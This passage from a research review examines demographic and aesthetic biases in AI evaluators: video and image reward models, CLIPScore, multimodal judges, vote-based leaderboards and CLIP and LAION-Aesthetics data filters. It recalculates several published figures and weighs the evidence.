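For the untuned model, the deviations are 0.6405 for White people, −0.2381 for Black people, −0.2333 for East Asian people and −0.1690 for Middle Eastern people. The last three are too low to be deviations from 1/7, which can't go below −0.143 because no share can be less than zero. Only four of the seven groups appeared in the videos, and their deviations add up to almost exactly zero, as they would if the researchers had subtracted 1/4 instead. Adding 1/4 back gives a White share of 89.05%, or 374 of the 420 videos.

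The other models need different baselines. Only two groups appeared after tuning with either version of HPSv2, so the baseline is 1/2, and five appeared after tuning with PickScore, so it is 1/5. With these baselines, every share corresponds to a whole number of videos, and the numbers for each model add up to 420:

| Reward used for tuning | Published White deviation | White | Middle Eastern | Black | East Asian | Latino | White share |
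|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 0.6405 | 374 | 34 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.3667 | 364 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.4286 | 390 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| PickScore | 0.6833 | 371 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 88% |

The recalculation changes the conclusions. Tuning with HPSv2.1 raised the White share by almost four percentage points and eliminated the few videos of Black people, although Cai and colleagues write that it improved the balance for both groups. The published deviation fell only because fewer groups appeared, which raised the baseline. They also report a large fall in Latino representation under HPSv2.1, but the untuned model had no videos in the Latino category, and the figure they quote, −0.4352, is the change in the gender measure for Latino people.

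A second table in the same paper gives different deviations for some of these models, but the same correction gives nearly the same White shares, about 89% before tuning and 87%, 93% and 89% afterwards. The problem also affects comparisons between existing models. T2V-Turbo-V1 has a lower published deviation for White people than VideoCrafter-2, but the recalculated White share is about 89% for both.

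None of the changes in the White share is statistically significant at the 5% level if one treats the videos as independent, though the rise under HPSv2.1 comes close. Simpson's index, which does not use the faulty baseline, also did not change significantly under any reward. In a check of 400 videos, the automatic labels matched the majority of human reviewers 99.0% of the time for gender but only 83.3% for ethnicity, so labeling errors also make a difference of two to four percentage points between models hard to trust.

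These figures neither support nor refute the racial drift that Abdel Magid and colleagues found when they optimised HPSv2. Their starting images were 62% White, so that share had room to rise substantially. A generator that starts at 89% White can show only a small rise, and it produces so few people from some groups that the experiment cannot measure how a reward affects those groups.

Cai and colleagues also measured whether a person's apparent ethnicity and gender stayed the same throughout a video. The share of videos with the same ethnicity label in all 16 frames rose from 56.7% before tuning to between 70.5% and 83.3% after. They argue that tuning makes stereotyped portrayals more persistent. But the stability measure does not show whether bias increased, because a consistent face is also a sign of a better video. Under PickScore, gender became more stable within videos even as the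 overall gender balance improved.

### Faces in tuned and optimised images

Mannering and colleagues tested whether rewards also make generated faces more attractive. To measure attractiveness, they fine-tuned DINOv3, an image model trained without captions, on human labels and ratings of real portraits. The classifier agreed with CelebA's labels 81% of the time. It contains no CLIP encoder, so it avoids the main weakness of the audit's race labels.

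Two of the tests trained a generator's weights by backpropagating the reward's gradient through the finished image and the generator. One tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, and the other tuned a generator of celebrity faces with PickScore. In both, average attractiveness rose over three rounds of training. In a comparison of 1,000 faces from the celebrity-face generator before and after training, many also became younger and more feminine, and labels often changed from non-White to White.

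The racial change should be interpreted cautiously because these tests had no neutral reward for comparison. In the audit, PickScore caused barely more racial drift than the fine-detail baseline.

The clearest test used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The researchers used ReNO to optimise the starting noise for 20 steps, with HPSv2.1 as the reward, on 5,000 images per generator. Average attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, so optimisation should have kept the faces unattractive, but its scores rose as the faces became more attractive, from 0.284 to 0.348 for PixArt-α.

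The classifier might partly respond to smoother skin or cleaner rendering. A run with plain CLIP as the reward would have tested how much of the change comes from optimisation in general. Still, a general improvement in rendering does not explain such a large shift against the prompt well. A user who asks such a system for an ordinary or plain face may not get one.

In a smaller test, the researchers optimised 300 PixArt-α images for 50 steps, using prompts for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face. A classifier trained on FairFace changed its gender label from male to female for 61 images and from female to male for 3. Most of the faces that changed age group became younger. The classifier labelled every face White before and after optimisation, so this test provides no information about race.

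These results suggest why HPSv2.1 moved the videos in Cai and colleagues' study so far towards women even though its average gender gap was small. The average gap compares finished pictures of men and women, whereas an optimiser makes many small changes to one picture. Each change that raises the score, such as a more oval face or rosier cheeks, may also make the person look more feminine. Optimising for a reward model can therefore turn men into women even if the model gives both similar scores. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and Mannering and colleagues did not test HPSv2.0, which moved the videos towards men.

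### Encoder, preference data or generator

The evidence on attractiveness covers every stage. People favoured attractive faces in real photographs. CLIP did not show this pattern, but four of the five preference models did, and optimising two of those models made faces more attractive. This evidence is more convincing than the evidence on race because the user study tested people's choices without a generator. But the 47 participants were not the annotators of the large datasets, so the study shows that such annotators could have had this bias but does not measure how much of it they put into the data.

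For gender, most of the evidence comes from two versions of HPSv2. The preference data changed between them, and the model also went from favouring men to slightly favouring women. PickScore adds little evidence, because neither the gender skew in its data nor its average difference from CLIP is clearly larger than chance would produce.

How biased CLIP appears depends on the caption and the images. It slightly favoured women in the scenes of everyday actions. With the caption "a photo of a face", however, its score rose when an edit made a face more masculine, with a correlation of 0.28. When Abdel Magid and colleagues altered pictures of people at work to maximise CLIP's score, a quarter of the women became men. So a reward model may seem to have gained a gender bias in one test and lost one in another. Researchers can call a bias new relative to CLIP only for the captions they tried.

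In the videos, the largest biases were present before any reward model was used. Of the people the untuned generator produced, 90% were men and 89% were White. Men were not a majority in the WebVid clips, so Cai and colleagues suggest that the bias toward men came from the image generator that the video model was built on. The clips over-represented White people, though much less than the generator's output did. A developer who replaced CLIP or HPSv2 with an unbiased scorer would still have to correct the generator.

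Cai and colleagues trained two reward models from the same CLIP encoder, one to favour men and the other to favour women. This tests how far the preference data alone can change the result. Neither study fine-tuned different encoders on the same preference data.

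## Tests of automated evaluators, from CLIPScore to multimodal judges

CLIPScore is a simpler case than the reward models because it involves no preference data, so any bias in it comes from CLIP. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, were the first to trace such a bias from the encoder to a metric and then to a model trained on that metric. They found gender bias in more than half of the concepts they tested, but the effect on the trained model was small.

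Multimodal language models now do much of this judging, and the source of their biases is harder to find. Their scores can depend on who is in a picture, although many of these models barely use the picture. No study has measured how much of their social bias comes from the image encoder.

### Captions with the gender swapped

Qiu and colleagues collected 92,049 images of men and women in 88 professions, doing 52 activities, or with one of 39 objects. Each image had a correct caption, such as "a woman who is a dentist", and a wrong one with the gender swapped. For each concept c and gender g, they calculated

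Acc(g, c) = share of images whose correct caption scores higher than the swapped one

They called a concept biased if the accuracy for women's images differed significantly from the accuracy for men's (p < 0.05).

By this test, CLIPScore was biased on 51.76% of professions, 61.54% of activities and 51.28% of objects, which average to 54.86%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. The test does not measure how large the gaps are. With 200 images per gender and accuracy of around 90%, a gap of six percentage points would be enough to count as bias.

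Some concepts had very uneven numbers of men and women, such as 620 male mechanics and 40 female ones. When Qiu and colleagues removed 15 such concepts, the overall figure fell to 50.86%. But they calculated the new percentages for activities and objects using the original number of concepts. Dividing by the number that remained gives 58% for activities and 50% for objects, so the imbalance mattered even less than they report.

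In their word lists, which don't match the percentages exactly, CLIPScore was more accurate on women's images for 69 concepts and on men's images for only 32, an imbalance that the overall figure hides. The 69 include "makeup artist" and "necklace", but also "soldier", "surgeon", "gun" and "cigar", which stereotypes do not explain. CLIPScore may tend to give higher scores to captions with the word "woman", which would raise its accuracy on women's images and lower it on men's. Cai and colleagues also found that CLIP leaned slightly towards women in scenes of everyday actions.

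### From the metric to a trained captioner

The next experiment used FIBER, an image-captioning model that got the person's gender wrong in 6.3% of the images. Qiu and colleagues made a corrected version of its output by swapping "man" and "woman" wherever FIBER had made this mistake. Both versions had an average CLIPScore of 66.2, and the uncorrected captions scored higher in 53.7% of direct comparisons.

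The two versions differ only where FIBER was wrong, so the 53.7% must effectively describe those images. These images are probably harder than average, because the person may be small or partly hidden. On them, CLIPScore is slightly worse than a coin toss at picking the caption with the right gender, so it gives developers no reason to choose the more accurate captioner. The uncorrected captions won 55.9% of comparisons in the activities category but only 39.7% in the objects category.

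Qiu and colleagues then trained FIBER to raise its CLIPScore. At each step, they sampled five captions for an image, scored them, and adjusted the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. After one pass through the data, the average CLIPScore had risen from 69.7 to 72.7 and the gender error rate from 6.3% to 6.8%. The share of concepts on which FIBER's errors differed significantly between men and women also rose, from 58.6% to 61.3%.

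The effect is small, about 460 more errors in 92,049 images, or 8% more than before. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (6.07–6.52% and 6.58–7.03%), so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the rise. But the intervals do not cover variation between training runs, and Qiu and colleagues report only one run. They also report no run on these images with a different reward, so some of the extra errors could come from further training of any kind.

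They did compare rewards on COCO, a standard set of photographs with human-written captions:

| Reward used for training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Gender errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 128.6 | 1.4% |
| CLIPScore | 77.6 | 130.9 | 1.6% |
| CIDEr | 75.3 | 142.2 | 1.2% |
| CLIPScore + CIDEr | 76.6 | 143.4 | 1.3% |

The results fall in the order expected if CLIPScore caused the errors, but the differences are too small to show whether it did. The confidence intervals for 1.4% and 1.6% mostly overlap (0.92–1.88% and 1.12–2.08%). The experiment shows that an encoder's bias can reach a model through a reward, and suggests that one short round of training transfers little of it, though longer training could transfer more.

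### Adding CIDEr, and what it requires

CIDEr, the other metric in the table, compares the phrases in a caption with those in human-written reference captions and gives rarer phrases more weight. If the reference says "woman", a caption that says "man" loses points. Qiu and colleagues propose adding the two scores:

H = CLIPScore(caption, image) + CIDEr(caption, references)

The sum of CLIPScore and CIDEr showed no gender bias on any concept. Its rank correlation with human ratings of captions was 0.538, higher than that of CLIPScore (0.515) or CIDEr (0.439) alone.

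The combined score showed no bias in this test because every reference caption named the correct gender and CIDEr dominates the sum. For one photo of a male nurse, CLIPScore gave 0.67 to the correct caption and 0.71 to the one with the gender swapped, while CIDEr gave them 7.00 and 3.00. The correct caption therefore gets the higher total despite CLIPScore's error, but the embeddings are as biased as before.

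The remedy also requires reference captions, so it loses CLIPScore's main advantage of working without them. It therefore suits benchmarks such as COCO but not filtering web images or scoring newly generated ones, which have no references. If the human captions guess a person's gender wrongly, the combined score will reward the same wrong guess.

### Multimodal language models as judges

A multimodal judge receives an image and written instructions and replies with a rating or a choice. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard (2024) tested such models with images that differed in perceived race, gender or body type, and found that these traits could significantly change the models' numerical ratings of the people shown.

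Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-Bench*, compared such judges with CLIP-type scorers on the same pictures. Their bias test covers 80 occupations and 60 university subjects. For each occupation, they edited an image to vary the person's age, race, gender, nationality and religion, with up to 1,080 combinations. The judge rated how likely it was that the person had that occupation, and an unbiased judge should give every version the same score. The benchmark uses three measures, all of which are higher for more equal scores:

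- ACC is the share of image pairs whose scores differ by less than a set threshold.
- NDS is 1 − σ/μ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and μ their mean.
- GES is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality better known from income statistics.

Averaging the published results by type of judge gives:

| Type of judge | ACC | NDS | GES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six scoring models, including CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2.1 | 52.4 | 77.3 | 87.4 |
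| Eleven open multimodal language models | 56.4 | 63.8 | 83.7 |
| Four proprietary multimodal language models | 64.5 | 76.0 | 89.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that multimodal language models give more accurate feedback on bias because they reason better. The averages support this only for the proprietary models, and only on two of the three measures. The scoring models do best on the third, NDS. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers asked for an unbiased score, and a language model can act on that request but CLIP cannot.

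A judge can also do well on ACC by giving almost everything the same score. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, has the highest ACC, at 83.7. In another part of the benchmark, where one of two images is visibly blurred or distorted, it chose the better image 12.4% of the time if ties count as errors and 51.6% if ties are left out. It must therefore have scored about three quarters of the pairs as equal, and its accuracy on the rest was close to chance. GPT-4o has a lower ACC, at 65.8, but it chose the better image in 97.6% of pairs. Its ACC is better evidence of how evenly it treats people, because its scores do reflect differences between images.

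NDS and GES have a different problem because they divide by the mean score, which can be close to zero or negative after Chen and colleagues rescale the scores to run from −1 to 1. For example, rescaled scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.54, which gives an NDS of −4.4. Small differences between judges on these two measures are therefore hard to interpret.

None of the three measures records which group gets the higher score, so a judge that always rates men higher could get the same results as one that rates men higher only for engineering. In the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues, VQAScore's ranking of White and Black people reversed between positive and negative captions. MJ-Bench would not reveal such a pattern.

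Chen and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from each of six judges and had people rank the resulting images for bias. The version trained with GPT-4o came first, with an average rank of 2.10, and the one trained with HPSv2.1 came second, with 2.21. The version trained with GPT-4-vision, which had the best ACC of the six judges, came fourth. The rank correlation between ACC and the human ranking was only 0.14, so a good bias score on the benchmark did not predict a less biased generator. However, the comparison covers only six judges, and people saw a single image per prompt, which gave them little chance to notice a skew that shows only across many images.

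### Whose taste a judge reflects

Unequal scores are clearly wrong when two pictures differ only in a person's race, but the case is less clear when people disagree about what they see. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, tested judges on 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American settings and half with mainland Chinese ones. Each image came with a question about taste or appropriateness. For instance, a convenience-store meal suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable food to many people in China.

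Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, rated each item from 1 to 5. Annotators within each group agreed well, but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12. Six multimodal models, three from American developers and three from Chinese developers, then rated the items using ten versions of the prompt, producing 37,560 ratings.

Overall, the models' ratings were closer to those of the Chinese annotators, with an average error of 1.03 points compared with 1.37 for the American annotators. Nearly all of the difference came from the Chinese images:

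| Images | Average error against American ratings | Average error against Chinese ratings |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Much of this apparent cultural bias arises because the models rarely give low scores. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. Suppose the American annotators give a picture 2 and the Chinese annotators give it 4. A judge that rates nearly everything between 3 and 5 will land closer to the Chinese rating, regardless of what it has learned about either culture. If the images were ones that Americans liked more than Chinese annotators did, the same judge would appear to lean towards American taste.

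Lee, Sharma and colleagues argue that a real cultural lean remains after correcting for how rarely the models give low scores. When told to answer as an American would, five of the six models still stayed closer to the Chinese ratings on Chinese images. But the instruction did not fully correct the shortage of low scores. On images that the American annotators rated 2 or below, even the most effective version of the instruction produced ratings that low only 22% to 27% of the time. The remaining lean could therefore still come from this shortage.

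The average ratings are also evidence against the models strongly preferring Chinese culture. American annotators rated the American images 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, while Chinese annotators rated the American images 0.85 points lower. The models rated the two sets almost equally, with the American images 0.16 points higher.

A model's country of origin made little difference. After controlling for the image and the prompt, American models leaned towards the Chinese ratings about 0.1 points less than Chinese models did, and a second measure, based on correlations, showed no significant difference. Showing the models five rated examples didn't help, and the lean on Chinese images grew slightly even when the examples came from American annotators.

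### Judges that ignore the image

Other failures have nothing to do with social groups. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, gave 26 models a question, an image and an answer, and asked for a score from 1 to 10. They then removed or replaced something the judge needed, and measured how far the score fell:

BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

where y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change. If a judge gives an answer 9 points with the image and 7 without it, BD is 2/8 = 0.25. A judge that drops to the minimum score gets 1. The benchmark has 1,804 samples, with questions written so that nobody can answer them properly without the image.

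| Judge | Image blacked out | Question removed | Both removed | Image swapped for an unrelated one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Without the question or the image, GPT-5.1 deducted only a fifth of the possible points. Results varied widely among models of similar general ability, which suggests that training matters more than ability here. LLaVA-Critic-72B, trained specifically for judging, did worse than most. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

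To address the objection that a judge with no image has no good score to give, Lee, Park and Im let three of the judges answer "N/A". The judges did so for 7% to 26% of the samples, and leaving those samples out hardly changed the overall results. Telling the judges to inspect the question, image and answer in turn helped somewhat, raising GPT-5 mini's average over all nine tests in the benchmark from 0.612 to 0.645.

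*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) examined what automated judges rely on. The judges chose between two answers to a question about an image, with and without the image, and the researchers compared their choices with people's. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, the image raised agreement by at most about four percentage points.

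The judges tended to choose the more informative answer, the one with more detail, explanation or context. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they also preferred that answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. People usually did so because the more informative answer contradicted the image. Zou and colleagues call this difference in agreement informativeness bias. It was 59.0 points here and ranged from 31.6 to 60.6 points across models and benchmarks. People preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs on this benchmark, so always picking the more informative one would match their choice 68% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did.

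Length explains only part of this bias. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, it was still between 26.0 and 45.5 points. A model would often answer the question correctly when asked directly, but choose the wrong answer as a judge. Zou and colleagues used the model's ability to answer correctly in BIRCH, a method in which the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges them, and then compares the originals with the merged answer. With BIRCH, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose to 75.8%, and its informativeness bias fell to 44.8 points.

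Neither benchmark varies the race, gender or age of the people shown, and Lee, Park and Im state that they left out social bias. Both also test judges on written answers, which a judge can score from the text alone. A judge of generated images has to use the images, so it may miss less of what they show.

An unreliable judge can still distort a test for social bias. A judge that ignores images would give two matched images the same score and appear fair, though the wording of a caption could still affect its score. A test with matched images is therefore informative only if the judge also passes a check that it uses the images. In MJ-Bench, GPT-4o passed such a check and LLaVA-1.5-7B did not.

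### The missing encoder experiment

None of the studies of judges swaps the image encoder while keeping the language model and training data fixed, so none can measure the encoder's share of a judge's social bias. MJ-Bench and *Jury Duty* compare finished models that differ in encoder, language model and training data. Ramos and colleagues swapped CLIP encoders under a fixed language model and found no significant link between an encoder's bias and the bias of the full model, but they tested captioning and question answering, not judging.

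MJ-Bench does contain the opposite comparison, because the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 use the same frozen CLIP image encoder with different language models. The smaller model had an ACC of 83.7 and the larger 69.7, so the parts added to the encoder can change the result considerably. This is weak evidence about social bias, because the smaller model's frequent ties explain much of its high ACC.

Research on multimodal models in general comes closer to separating the components, but the results disagree:

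- *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) traced gender bias through the parts of a model used for object detection, and found that the image encoder contributed much more than the text encoder or the layers that combine the two.
- *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reduced bias in one part of a model at a time. The image encoder was the more biased part in CLIP, but the text side was in PaliGemma2, a multimodal language model.
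- *VIGNETTE* (2025) asked Llama 3.2 to choose between people with and without images. With images, it chose British and other European identities more often, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani ones less often.

The Llama comparison shows that adding images changes the bias, but not which component is responsible. The encoder could represent some faces less favourably, or the language model could apply its own stereotypes to an accurate description. The difference between CLIP and PaliGemma2 suggests that the responsible component may vary from judge to judge.

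The evidence suggests that the encoder is not the main reason models neglect images. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) reports that freezing the image encoder while training LLaVA-NeXT barely changed how much the model over-relied on text, and attributes the problem mainly to training a model to predict the next word. But this result doesn't show what replacing the encoder would do, and it concerns over-reliance on text rather than social bias.

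### Leaderboards based on human votes

Human judges do not solve the problem either. Leaderboards such as LMArena show visitors two generated images, ask which is better, and turn the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If model A has rating R_A and model B has R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After each vote, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the change.

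Mannering and colleagues applied this system to the votes from their user study, in which people tended to rank attractive faces higher. They compared a group of less attractive real photographs (average attractiveness rating 34.1 out of 100) with a group of more attractive generated faces (67.9). Both groups started at 1500, with K = 64. Over 10,000 simulations with the votes in random order, the generated faces finished at 1561.9 on average and the real ones at 1438.1, a lead of 124 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The lead was 117 points among participants who ranked by quality and 131 among those who ranked by aesthetic preference.

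When the researchers chose more attractive real faces and less attractive generated ones, the real faces led by 12 rating points, equivalent to winning about 52% of comparisons. The attractiveness gap was much smaller than in the earlier test, with scores of 63.5 and 53.7, so the two results are not directly comparable. In further simulations with gaps of different sizes, the real faces' rating generally rose with their relative attractiveness.

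Mannering and colleagues describe these as constructed scenarios that show a vulnerability, not as measurements of any existing leaderboard. They picked the faces to differ in attractiveness, whereas real leaderboards include prompts for landscapes, logos and much else. The standard error of 0.6 points covers only the random order of the votes, not the choice of participants.

The simulation contains no encoder or reward model, so its bias comes entirely from people's votes. That bias could still reinforce the bias in reward models. Mannering and colleagues checked the 18 open-weight image generators on LMArena's leaderboard in August 2026 and found that at least 10 had been through some form of preference training. If that training makes faces more attractive, voters may reward the change, and the higher ranking would look like independent confirmation that the generator had improved.

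## Audits of datasets filtered with embedding scores

Filters keep or discard training data for the next model based on embedding scores. Two audits have examined which people and content these filters retain. The similarity filter behind the DataComp dataset widened the gap between images of men and women and greatly raised the share of English captions. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor kept images unusually often when their captions were about women and unusually rarely when they were about men or LGBTQ+ people. Neither audit trained a model on the filtered data, so evidence about later models has to come from other studies, which mostly measured accuracy rather than social bias.

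### How a threshold enlarges a small gap

A similarity filter keeps an image-caption pair if its cosine exceeds a threshold t. If a group's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of the group that survives is

1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose groups A and B are equally common. Their cosines have the same standard deviation, 0.04, but A's mean is 0.20 and B's is 0.19. The two groups overlap so much that a random pair from A outscores a random pair from B only 57% of the time. A threshold still separates them:

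| Threshold | Share of A kept | Share of B kept | A's share of the filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.22 | 30.9% | 22.7% | 58% |
| 0.28 | 2.28% | 1.22% | 65% |
| 0.32 | 0.135% | 0.058% | 70% |

The gap in means is the same in every row, but a stricter threshold cuts further into the tail of both curves, and the tail thins out faster for the group whose mean is further from the threshold. Differences in spread also affect pass rates. If both means were 0.20 but B's standard deviation were 0.045, B would be nearly three times as likely as A to pass at 0.32.

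*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) lists the thresholds that dataset builders have used with OpenAI's CLIP. LAION-400M required a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, and the English part of LAION-5B required at least 0.28. LAION-5B as a whole kept about one image-text pair in ten. DataComp keeps the top-scoring 30%, which gives a cut-off of 0.281 with a smaller version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one, so a threshold means little unless the encoder is known. The builders chose these cut-offs based on how well the resulting models did on standard benchmarks rather than on who remained in the data.

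### What the similarity filter removed

Hong and colleagues applied the DataComp rule to the small version of CommonPool, the unfiltered collection behind DataComp. They scored 12.8 million pairs with the larger CLIP and kept the top 3.84 million. They then compared pass rates, the share of each group that the filter kept.

CommonPool has no demographic information about the people in it, so the auditors had to infer groups. They searched captions for identity words, ran a language detector, and looked up each website's domain and server location. For images, they put a sample of 100,000 through Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis service, and kept the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face.

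This sample had 42.1% more images labelled male than female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Men's share of the faces rose from 58.7% to 62.1%. About 29% of men's images passed the filter, compared with about 25% of women's. If the scores follow bell curves, a gap of only 0.12 standard deviations between the means would produce this difference. Under the same assumptions, a filter that keeps about one image in a thousand would make men's images 47% more likely than women's to pass, compared with 15% here.

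As a check, the researchers labelled the faces by comparing their CLIP embeddings with portraits from the Chicago Face Database. With these labels, the pass rates were 27.6% for men and 24.9% for women. The agreement is useful, though the labels come from the same kind of embedding as the filter. Among the youngest faces, however, female ones were both more common and more likely to pass, and the pattern reversed above the age of 20.

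Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for their general finding that groups already rare in the raw data pass the filter less often and so become rarer still. Their gender results fit this pattern, but it describes their race results poorly. White people made up 66.8% of the faces, yet their images passed less often than those of Black and Latino people. Only images of Asian people had a lower pass rate. The highest pass rate the study reports for a racial group is 35%, for Black men, compared with 29% for Black women.

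The way people write captions may be part of the reason. If they mention race mainly when a person is not White, captions for Black people will more often name something visible in the picture, which should raise the cosine similarity. The race labels are also uncertain. On held-out portraits, the method identified race correctly 90.6% of the time overall but only 65.0% for Latino women.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed at much lower rates than captions with other identity words. But other identity words can have high pass rates. For example, 61% of captions containing "woman" or "women" passed, twice the rate for the whole pool. A word could therefore have a much lower pass rate than other identity words and still pass as often as the average caption.

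Pass rates differed most clearly by language. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample and passed 48% of the time, which implies a pass rate of about 20% for captions in other languages. Filtering therefore raised the English share to about 57%. Among other languages, Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the highest pass rates, and rarer languages generally had lower ones. Data from web addresses and servers outside the West also passed less often.

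### Prejudice in the encoder or habits in the captions

The similarity filter has no trained scoring layer, so the possible sources of these gaps are the encoder and the pairs themselves. The encoder's limits are an obvious cause of the language gap, because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions and a correct Thai caption is unlikely to get a high cosine similarity. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the gap between Western and other regions shrank, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Language therefore seems to explain much of the geographic gap.

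The filter keeps 61% of pairs whose captions mention women, but only about 25% of pairs whose images show a woman's face. The rates can differ this much because they cover different pairs. A picture of a woman may have a caption in Turkish, a product code or just a name, while a caption containing the word "woman" is in English and often describes the picture. Auditing only captions could therefore suggest that the filter favours women, and auditing only faces could suggest the opposite.

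Pass rates also differ by type of website. Stock-photo sites had the highest rate, 20 percentage points above the next type, probably because their captions list what is visible so that buyers can find the images. If such sites show one group more than another, images of that group will pass more often even if the encoder scores all groups alike. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that captioning practices could produce gaps without a biased encoder.

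The LGBTQ+ result may have a similar explanation. A photograph rarely shows anyone's sexuality, so an encoder could give a pair a lower cosine similarity just because the caption mentions something the image doesn't show. The encoder could also have learned hostile associations from the web. The pairs are missing from the filtered data in either case, but scoring the same images with and without the LGBTQ+ term, and with terms for other invisible traits such as religion or profession, would help to separate the two explanations.

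The study also lists common words whose captions passed the filter more often when they included words for one gender. "Queen", "girl" and "valentines" did better with words for women, and "technology", "career" and "person" with words for men. Many of the listed words seem to fit stereotypes, though "texas" and "comfortable" are also on the list. The researchers picked the 20 largest gaps in each direction from all words with at least 100 captions. Some of these words are probably noise, because with only 50 captions per gender, chance alone can produce a gap of 20 points.

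A known weakness in the encoder does not always produce the expected filtering. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which OpenAI's CLIP struggled to retrieve images of recent subjects such as Covid-19. Hong and colleagues nevertheless found that CLIP's filter had slightly higher, rather than lower, pass rates for newer web addresses, judging by when the Internet Archive first recorded them. The two findings are compatible, because the archive had dates for only 22.7% of the addresses and most new images do not show new subjects. They are a good reason to measure a filter directly instead of predicting its behaviour from tests of the encoder.

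### Captions above and below an aesthetic score of 6.5

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited a much stricter filter in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. The LAION-Aesthetics dataset contains the roughly 1.2 billion images from LAION-5B that have English captions and a predicted aesthetic score of at least 4.5. Only about 625,000, or one in 1,900, score 6.5 or higher. Researchers often use this small set to fine-tune image generators. By the arithmetic above, even a slight difference in average score could change the set's make-up considerably.

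For each identity word, the audit calculated the pointwise mutual information

PMI = log [ P(kept | word in caption) / P(kept) ]

where "kept" means a score of at least 6.5. A value of 0 means that images with the word pass at the average rate, and a negative value means that they pass less often. For "Latino" and its variants, the PMI was −0.95, which corresponds to 39% of the average rate if the logarithm is natural and 52% if it has base 2.

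"Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity words. Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people had negative PMI. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians did better than those mentioning Jews or Muslims, and captions mentioning Asian or African people did better than those mentioning European people.

Some of these values rest on very few images. "Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 of the captions above 6.5, or about 2.5% of them, compared with 102 for "gay", 20 for "lesbian", 9 for "transgender", 2 for "bisexual" and none for "non-binary". Every image in the comparison, including the baseline, had already passed LAION's similarity filter and scored at least 4.5, so the audit measures only the last step of the selection.

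The audit counts words in captions rather than people in images, so it counts a landscape print advertised as a gift for women under women but does not count a portrait captioned only with an actor's name. The result for women is therefore evidence that the predictor favours the kinds of images whose captions mention women. It does not show that a picture of a woman scores higher than the same picture of a man, and it cannot be combined with the face counts of Hong and colleagues to calculate how many women remain after both filters.

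One possible explanation is the mix of websites the images come from. The 25 most common sources supply 36% of the images scoring above 4.5 and 52% of those scoring above 6.5. Many of the sources that appear only in the list for the higher threshold are sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. Captions on these sites may use the word "woman" more often than captions in online shops do, for instance in titles of portraits. Comparing captions within each website would test this.

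### Museum collections and paintings

To see which art the predictor favours, Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5:

| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
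| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

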